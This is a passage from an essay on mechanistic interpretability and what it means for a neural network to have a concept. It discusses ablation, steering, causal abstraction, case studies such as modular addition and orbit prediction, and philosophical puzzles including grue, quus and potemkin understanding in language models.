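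The union is also useful to later layers, which can respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on interpretability, argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. It also warns that a list of cases is not yet an abstraction, citing a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so has no number system. By this reasoning, the dog-head neuron can represent something abstract if the rest of the network treats its cases alike.

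A union of this kind generalises only as far as its branches do. It could recognise a new breed from either side if both branches use features that many breeds share, but a head seen from directly above might activate neither branch.

### Switching a neuron off

Ablation means switching off part of a network, often by setting its activation to zero. It tests Freiesleben's condition that if a part represents a concept, it must affect what the network can do with that concept.

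Freiesleben argues that single neurons do poorly on this test, relying on experiments by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. By Freiesleben's account, removing a unit lowered accuracy on a class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 units matched to *aeroplane* in another network would probably do little harm to its recognition of aeroplanes.

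Zhou and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their results. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The largest drop was 50 points, on the waterfall class, after removing a unit that responded to waterfalls. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

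Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. These results make Freiesleben's guess about the 37 aeroplane units less plausible, although Zhou and colleagues chose units for the damage they caused and not for their labels. Labels carried some information about function, since a simple classifier that was given how well a unit matched various labelled concepts correctly predicted 39% of the time which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy when that unit was removed.

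A researcher who removes the dog neuron should measure separately how much worse the network becomes at recognising dogs in photographs and in sketches. If only the recognition of photographed dogs gets worse, the neuron's response to sketches may play no part in how the network labels them.

### Why a small effect can mislead

Removing a neuron may do little harm because the network holds the same information elsewhere. If either of two neurons is enough for a task, the network fails at it only when both are removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found signs of this in an image classifier, where removing pairs of units could do more damage than the two single removals combined.

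Language models can also seem to repair themselves when a part is removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers removed one layer of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and a later layer appeared to take over the removed layer's function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates how much of a head's effect such repair can hide. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

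Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these later components don't switch on in response to the damage. Some of them were opposing the signal all along, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 components they could test, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

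contribution = a + γλ

For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, which makes the component a counterweight. For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = −1, a counterweight contributes −0.5 normally and +0.5 when the signal is gone, and this 1-point increase hides part of the damage. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average also leaves a different amount of signal for each input, so two ablations of the same neuron may not be comparable.

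If changing a neuron has little effect, that is weaker evidence that the network lacks the concept when other neurons carry the same information or offset the change. But this doesn't support the claim that a single neuron holds the concept. If ten neurons carry the same information, or a direction across hundreds of them does, the network may have the concept even though no single neuron is essential to it.

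### Forcing a feature up

Steering adds a signal instead of removing one, so copies elsewhere in the network are less of a problem. In the best-known example, steering made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but not how much it contributes at ordinary strength. Steering also can't distinguish a union from a shared route, because it bypasses everything that normally activates the feature.

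The parts of a network that most influence its answers may also differ from those that respond most consistently to a concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as *antonym*, in four language models. They presented each relation in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They then ranked attention heads by how much copying a head's activation helped the model answer correctly, and separately by how similar a head's activations were for the same relation in different formats. In all four models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads.

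Opiełka and colleagues added up the activations of the top heads on each list and used the sums to steer the models. In one example, they steered Llama 3.1 70B towards an English antonym when it was about to translate "salty" into French. The table shows which output's probability rose most, in percentage points.

| Format that supplied the activations | Heads with the most influence | Heads with the most consistent response |
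|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French | Start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across the experiments, the consistent heads usually had smaller effects but worked more reliably when the format changed. The most influential heads mixed the relation with the format. Looking for the concept only where ablation does the most damage might therefore miss the heads that generalise best.

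### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test because it requires the network's internal states to work like the steps of a stated procedure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised procedure is to decide whether the first pair matches, decide whether the second pair matches, and then compare the two decisions.

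To test this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the state that supposedly represents the first decision from one run into the other. The researcher uses the procedure to predict what the answer should become.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | Shoe, shoe (same) | Tree, cup (different) | No |
| Input 2 | Hat, key (different) | Lamp, lamp (same) | No |
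| Input 1 with the first decision from input 2 | Different | Different | Yes |

The network answers "no" to each input on its own, so a "yes" after a swap can't come from copying the answer. If such predictions hold across many swaps, the copied state plays the role of *same* or *different* for the first pair.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small handmade network that passes this test. Two of its neurons compare x₁ and x₂, the numbers that stand for the first pair. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both change negative results to zero. For 5 and 5, both output 0. For 5 and 3, they output 2 and 0. Each neuron outputs 0 for some unequal numbers, but both output 0 only when the numbers are equal, so they represent sameness only together.

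In earlier work, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that matched each decision in a trained network that had learned the task and generalised. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new directions that combine several neurons. For example, suppose one neuron holds the sum of the two decisions and another holds their difference. Copying either neuron's activation alters both decisions. Adding the two activations gives twice the first decision, so a researcher can copy that total without changing the second decision.

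The layer in which the researcher makes the swap also matters. In the dog network, the routes for photographs and drawings have already joined at the dog neuron, so a swap there would work whether the network uses a union or a shared route. A swap in an earlier layer could distinguish the two.

### How swaps mislead

If researchers allow any mathematical redescription of the activations, the test becomes too easy to pass. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others that, under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task then implements every procedure for solving it. Restricting the search to simple redescriptions, such as rotations, makes a match more informative.

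A swap can also work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. In a version with simple numbers, the first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but any activation it had would be doubled and added to the output. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. For an input of 1, the activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1.

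Now suppose a researcher uses an input of 5 and swaps only the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. This adds 2 to each, so the activations become 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third neuron, which alone determines the output in normal use. The researcher can expose the illusion by leaving out the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. Swapping the second neuron alone changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs. Researchers disagree about how far this illusion explains results in real networks.

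Searching for the direction with the largest effect creates a related problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that swapping a learned direction often changes a language model's output more than swapping the whole state that contains it. In one small model that judged film reviews, the effect was three times as large. The effects of swapping the direction and the rest of the state approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole, so the rest must have had an opposite effect about twice as large as that of the whole. When they trained the search to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not in itself better evidence that a direction represents a concept.

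A direction may also work only for the kinds of input that researchers used to find it. Geiger and colleagues therefore connect good explanations with generalisation, in that a procedure explains a network well if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. For the dog network, a researcher could find a direction in an intermediate layer using photographs alone, then swap the values along it between a sketch of a dog and a sketch of a cat. If the network then labels the dog as a cat and the cat as a dog, photographs and sketches share at least part of the mechanism at that layer.

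## Comparing good generalisation with the method behind it

Researchers usually know how well a network generalises but not what method it uses. In a few cases they know a good deal about both, mostly because the network is small or its task has an exact right answer. They can use these cases to check how much can be inferred about a network's method from its success on new examples.

### Addition on a circle

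The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

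The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking.

By then the network had arranged the numbers around a circle. It represented a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 360°/113. It combined two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry:

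cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gave each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.866 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the position of 1 o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1.

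With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answer 0.998. The network widened this gap by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Consecutive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relied on these circles. When they removed all five, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, the network did slightly better.

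They also measured throughout training how the network performed with only the five circles, and how it performed without them. The circular method grew steadily before the jump in accuracy. The jump came as weight decay, a part of training that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. This is evidence against the necessity claim, because for a time the network contained a general method and still did badly on new pairs.

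The rule is exact, but it covers a narrow range. The test used new pairs of familiar numbers, so it was a held-out test rather than an out-of-distribution one. The network has no input for 113 or 200. If the training data had left out every pair containing 57, nothing in training would have led the network to place 57 at the correct angle.

### A second circular method

Two networks can compute the same sums by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A similar network, whose attention did not depend on the input, used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

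The Pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The two methods give an answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza method less reliable for numbers far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the right answer would score 0.97 for 12 + 1 and 0.71 for 5 + 8, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores zero. The network used several circles, which helps because numbers far apart on one may be close together on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

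A researcher could tell the two methods apart by their output scores, without examining any neurons, but not by checking only whether the answers were right. In the Pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were. This dependence was much weaker in the Clock network.

It is debatable whether these are two methods or two versions of one, since both place numbers on circles and find the direction of the sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles in simple two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

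### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and some use a much less orderly method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its activation on a different problem to find which neurons affected the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce correct answers.

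Most of these neurons follow a crude rule. One fires for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171. Other neurons respond, for example, when the first number is even or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

No single rule gives the answer, but several rules together can. Suppose a second neuron favours answers ending in 8 and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. Then 158 is the only answer that all three neurons favour. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

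They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. The models still solved many of the problems the rule covered because other rules also supported the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues examined snapshots of one model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training and found no sign of grokking. The final set of rules built up gradually, and partial rules already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic.

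This is close to a pattern collection, but the researchers chose the types of rule to look for, and a more systematic method might look like a bag of rules when viewed one neuron at a time. For instance, a neuron that fires for every tenth answer could be part of a method that places numbers on a circle with ten positions. An earlier study found wave-like features in language models fine-tuned on addition, but Nikankin and colleagues consider these only part of the mechanism. They also note that the models they studied read a number such as 226 as one symbol. Models that read each digit separately might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

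More testing would have given some warning that Llama3-8B doesn't use an exact procedure, because it gets some of these problems wrong. But mistakes alone don't show that a model uses a bag of heuristics, since a child who knows the procedure also makes them. On average, more of the rule-following neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so the mistakes didn't occur where rules were lacking. But in total, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

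It is also unclear how much of this success is generalisation. Nikankin and colleagues chose problems that the models answered correctly rather than problems absent from the training data, and web text contains many sums with small numbers.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict new cases almost perfectly without the concept that researchers expect it to use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Newton explained such orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

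F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues developed an "inductive bias probe" to find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this. It resembles teaching a fact about some members of a category to see where the fact spreads:

1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state of a solar system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this quantity.
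3. Record what the copy predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 different quantities, each time starting from the original network.

If the network organises orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But the copies often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, then used software to find a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same software recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the true state.

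A possible objection is that orbits don't contain the information needed to pass the test. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun, so representing a planet's mass would do little to help a network that only predicts positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. A network that understood the law could use these to work out the effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it too produced a meaningless formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

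The probe can also only test for a concept that the researcher has specified, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network that fails may be using a different one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers can learn to treat orbits as ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

They first identify a fault in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared on its internal map as four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have worked out the force.

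Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler version of the task, with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training to make the networks robust to their own small errors. They then tested how well a linear formula could read different quantities from the activations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Past positions the network could use | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Fit for the force |
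|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

The networks given a long history of positions seem to have fitted an ellipse to the path and continued it, while those given only two positions seem to have calculated something like a force. The networks with the longer history made better predictions.

Liu and colleagues don't count fitting ellipses as understanding, because it describes a planet's path without explaining it. But *ellipse* is a compact concept too, so these networks may have learned a concept other than the expected one, rather than a collection of patterns. The evidence for either concept is incomplete, since a network doesn't necessarily use everything that researchers can read from its activations. Every orbit in the simpler task had the same central mass, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass.

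A different behavioural test could distinguish the two methods. If something knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that calculated forces would need only two positions after the knock to predict well again. A network that fitted one ellipse to the whole history would predict badly for longer, because the history would contain parts of two ellipses.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to networks trained on games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board. The networks usually chose legal moves. When fine-tuned to report the position of the discs, they often made errors, but the reported board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting moves and lost others.

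In one Othello experiment, a transformer trained on games scored 0.703 on the probe for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never trained on games scored 0.708 and 0.843. A model can therefore score well on this version of the probe without knowing anything about Othello.

### A perfect score without an object

The new solar systems in the orbit study were of the same general kind as those in training. *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) describes a network that scored perfectly on combinations missing from its training data but did not represent the objects it was supposed to move.

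Each image showed a square or cross, in red or blue, on a black canvas, and the network had to move the shape up or left. The training data contained four of the eight combinations: a red square moving up, a blue square moving up, a red cross moving up and a red square moving left. The hardest test was a blue cross moving left, because no two of those three properties had occurred together in training. An answer counted only if every pixel was correct.

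A standard transformer, a convolutional network, a simpler network and a network designed to recognise objects produced no correct images on this test. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis's own network was right 100% of the time.

Their network produces its output by copying whole rows of the input to new positions, then whole columns. To move a square up, it moves everything in the square's rows, including the canvas on either side. The canvas is plain black, so the result looks as if only the square had moved.

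Dimitriadis and Samothrakis showed this by tracing where each output pixel came from. A program that finds the shape and moves only the shape would leave the canvas pixels in place. Their network moved the shape's pixels correctly but also moved many canvas pixels. It had no representation that separated the object from its background.

The result shows that success on new combinations is not sufficient for having the concept of an object. The network succeeded because its design suited the task, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often reach perfect scores in this way. The network did apply the same movement to every shape and colour, so it arguably had a general way of representing *up* and *left*.

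Further tests of behaviour could have revealed the problem. The network would fail if the image also contained a white dot beside the shape and the dot had to stay in place, because the network can't move part of a row. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also tried a different task, rotating shapes by 90 or 180 degrees. The same design failed to generalise, as one would expect, since a quarter turn changes rows into columns.

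### One picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks whose outputs match even more closely. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture, in one case of a skull.

The first skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and the two skulls look identical.

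A hidden neuron also has one activation for each pixel, so researchers can draw them as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the picture becomes symmetrical in an early layer, and later neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues also saw the difference when they varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. The researchers call this kind of disorder a "fractured entangled representation" because the network splits one regularity into separate pieces and mixes them with unrelated ones.

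A network can look disorderly neuron by neuron even if a rotation of its activations would reveal a simple structure, as with the network that decided whether two pairs matched. The same might be true of the trained network, which Kumar and colleagues had examined one neuron at a time. They also tried another set of directions and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder skull continued to vary in meaningful ways.

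This is good evidence about these networks, but how far it extends to others is uncertain. The paper analyses only three Picbreeder pictures in depth, and people had selected those networks over many generations. Its evidence about language models is much thinner. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. The model may have used separate mechanisms for the two sums, or a shared one that the animal words disrupted.

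The skulls show that two networks can agree on every input in a test and still differ inside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case theoretically, where two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data but respond differently to an intervention. The skulls are not an example of generalisation, though, because the trained network learned from every pixel.

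No test within the picture could tell the two networks apart. But both can receive positions beyond its edges, where nobody has selected or trained their output. The Picbreeder network would probably continue the picture with much the same symmetry on both sides, while nothing in the trained network's training would lead it to do so.

### The cases against the six standards

The table applies the six standards for having a concept to each case. The concept is the sum of two numbers in the first two rows, force in the third, a movable object in the fourth, and the symmetry of the skull in the last two.

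| Case | Performance | Method | Standards met | Would another test of behaviour reveal the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Nearly 100% on new pairs | Angles on several circles | All except inferential role, within a fixed set of numbers | Yes, if it records the output scores |
| Arithmetic in language models | Good but imperfect | Many partial rules | Sorting for most problems, and functional role for the neurons as a group | In part, through the errors |
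| Orbits | Over 99.99% of variation explained in new solar systems | Uncertain, perhaps fitting ellipses | None shown | Yes, by fine-tuning or by disturbing an orbit |
| Moving shapes | 100% on new combinations | Copying whole rows and columns | Sorting, if correct movement is enough | Yes, by adding something that must stay still |
| Picbreeder skull | Every pixel | Shared features for both sides | Functional role and unification | Perhaps, beyond the edges of the picture |
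| Trained skull | Every pixel | Irregular patches | None shown, although the output is symmetrical | Perhaps, beyond the edges of the picture |

The addition network generalises well because it represents each sum with one internal direction, whichever pair of numbers produced it, and represents each number the same way in every pair. It doesn't meet the inferential-role standard, because nothing connects its sums with subtraction or counting. By that standard, a language model that adds using an untidy set of rules might come closer to having the concept of addition, because it can also use numbers in prices, dates and recipes.

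The moving-shapes network is hardest to classify under the recombination standard. It answered correctly for every new combination of colour, shape and direction, as a network that met the standard should. But the standard requires one internal state for the object that can combine with different movements, and this network had no such state.

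## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Suppose a researcher shows the dog network ten of 20 pictures and it labels all ten correctly. It could still label each of the other ten "dog" or "not a dog", so 2^10, or 1,024, ways of sorting the whole set agree with the results so far. Only one is correct for all 20 pictures. Half of the 1,024 label the eleventh picture "dog" and half don't, so testing it would leave 512. But if the researcher treats all 1,024 as equally likely, the first ten successes don't make a correct eleventh answer any more likely than a wrong one. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule avoided this difficulty only because it compared two explanations.

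Choosing the test pictures at random helps. A network that is wrong about five of the 20 would have only a 1.6% chance of passing ten random tests without an error, though one that is wrong about two would have a 24% chance. Passing random tests is therefore evidence against widespread errors, but only within the set from which the researcher drew the pictures. Philosophers have concentrated on cases that nobody could have included in that set.

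### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far was green, and because t hasn't arrived, every one was also grue. The observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds after t.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains that whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial on that ground. Let "bleen" mean blue before t and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before t and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in the way we classify things and justify our conclusions.

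A neuron could follow a similar rule, such as firing for dogs in photographs and pencil sketches but for teapots in charcoal drawings. The classifier whose answers reversed when the top-left pixel turned yellow followed a rule of this kind. A researcher could discover the rule by turning that pixel yellow, but only if they thought to test it.

Simplicity could favour the ordinary rule, but Goodman's example shows that which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to state it. A network's design and training determine its vocabulary, making some rules easy to learn and others hard or impossible. A network that receives only pixels, with no information about the date, cannot learn "grue". It therefore makes sense to ask which rules are simple for a particular network, although they may not be the ones that are simple for people.

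The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a different reply, based on evolution. He argued that green things look alike to us because noticing green helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust the categories that come naturally to us. The dog network did not evolve, but it was trained on photographs that people took and labelled. That training favours grouping dogs together, though not necessarily by the properties that people notice.

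### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke applied a similar puzzle to meaning. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defined "quus" as an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit both operations. You now answer that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant "plus" all along and not "quus", which would make the correct answer 5.

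Goodman's puzzle is about what we may predict, while Kripke's is about which answers would be correct, so Kripke's would remain even if we could predict every answer you will ever give. Kripke argued that always being disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 does not make it true that you meant "plus", because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If your dispositions determined what you meant, someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit would mean some other operation and never get a sum wrong. People also aren't disposed to give any answer for numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

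Kripke argued that pointing to a machine doesn't help. A machine is finite too. It can also break down, and we can call something a breakdown only if we already know which operation the machine was supposed to perform.

The puzzle is less troubling for the network that learned modular addition, which has only 12,769 possible inputs. A researcher can test them all, and then no rival like "quus" fits the answers. Nobody can do this for ordinary addition or for pictures of dogs.

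### Dog, or dog-or-fox-at-dusk

Suppose the dog neuron also fires for foxes at dusk. We would naturally say that it represents dogs and sometimes fires in error. But if a neuron represents whatever makes it fire, this one represents *dog-or-fox-at-dusk*, and firing for a fox at dusk is not an error. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Further tests don't solve it, because every new false alarm can be added to the disjunction.

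One reply is that training can give the neuron the function of representing dogs. If the training photographs included foxes at dusk labelled "fox", training would have adjusted the neuron's weights to reduce its firing for them, so firing now would count as an error. If there were no such photographs, training did not select for or against the response, and the neuron's function could be to represent only dogs or to represent anything that is either a dog or a fox at dusk.

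Biology has the same difficulty. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, and around a pond, most such things are flies. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog's visual cells represent flies or small dark moving things, because catching either would have kept its ancestors alive equally well.

Fodor proposed instead that errors depend on correct responses, but not the reverse. Foxes at dusk make the neuron fire only because dogs do, whereas dogs would make it fire even if foxes didn't. Researchers could test this on the dog network by retraining one copy until the neuron ignores foxes at dusk and another until it ignores dogs. If Fodor is right and the neuron represents dogs, it should still fire for dogs in the first copy but no longer fire for foxes in the second. The result might depend on the retraining method, though, because many different changes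 to the weights can stop a neuron from responding to dogs.

### A table of every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse as sensibly as a person without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine looks up a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. All the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

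A table could also hold the right label for every possible picture. For black-and-white pictures of only 20 by 20 pixels, it would need 2^400 entries, or about 10^120, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The table's size doesn't refute Block, who only needed it to be possible in principle to show that good behaviour and intelligence are different things. But a researcher studying a real network can rule out any table too large to fit inside it.

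The same argument applies to addition. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, or 81 million pairs for every weight in a network with a trillion weights. Suppose a network correctly answers 300 of these sums, chosen at random. If it were wrong on 1% of all such sums, it would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right, so its error rate is probably below 1%. It can't have stored that many answers separately, so it must use a more compact method. That method could still be a large set of partial rules, like the ones researchers found in language models.

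Someone who thinks that having a concept is just having an ability can accept that Block's machine has the concepts it appears to have. They can treat the 1,024 ways of sorting the pictures as ordinary uncertainty about how far an ability extends, like uncertainty about whether a good swimmer could cross a particular lake. But they still have to specify the ability, which means deciding whether firing for a fox at dusk is a lapse in the ability to detect dogs or an exercise of the ability to detect dogs and foxes.

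### Exams written for people

We rarely worry about "grue" when we examine students. If a student defines a haiku correctly and recognises a few, we assume the student knows what a haiku is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and that we should not assume the same of language models.

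They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 for a valid use and 0 for an invalid one. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a set of test items, with none to spare, for which:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, a person who gets every item in the keystone set right must have understood the concept. For example, suppose that people only ever take a haiku to be one of four things:

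- a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is the correct idea here
- a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables
- any poem with three lines
- any short poem about nature.

Two poems about traffic are then enough for a test, one with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables and one with lines of 4, 4 and 4. Only someone with the correct idea will accept the 5-7-5 poem and reject the other, but a model that accepts any poem whose first line has five syllables will pass too. These two answers would leave one interpretation if people's four were the only possible ones, but if a model could accept or reject 20 poems, including these two, in any combination, they would leave 262,144 possible ways of sorting them.

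Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in a keystone set right but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

To look for such cases, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where a model had given a correct definition, it then had to use the concept in three ways:

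| Task | Failure rate | What the rate means |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27.5% of answers were wrong; the scale sets guessing at 1 |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% of answers were wrong |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% of answers were wrong |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

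Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to judge whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.64, where 1 means no better than guessing. The score for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was 0.03. High inconsistency suggests that a model has no settled interpretation of the concept, rather than a settled but mistaken one.

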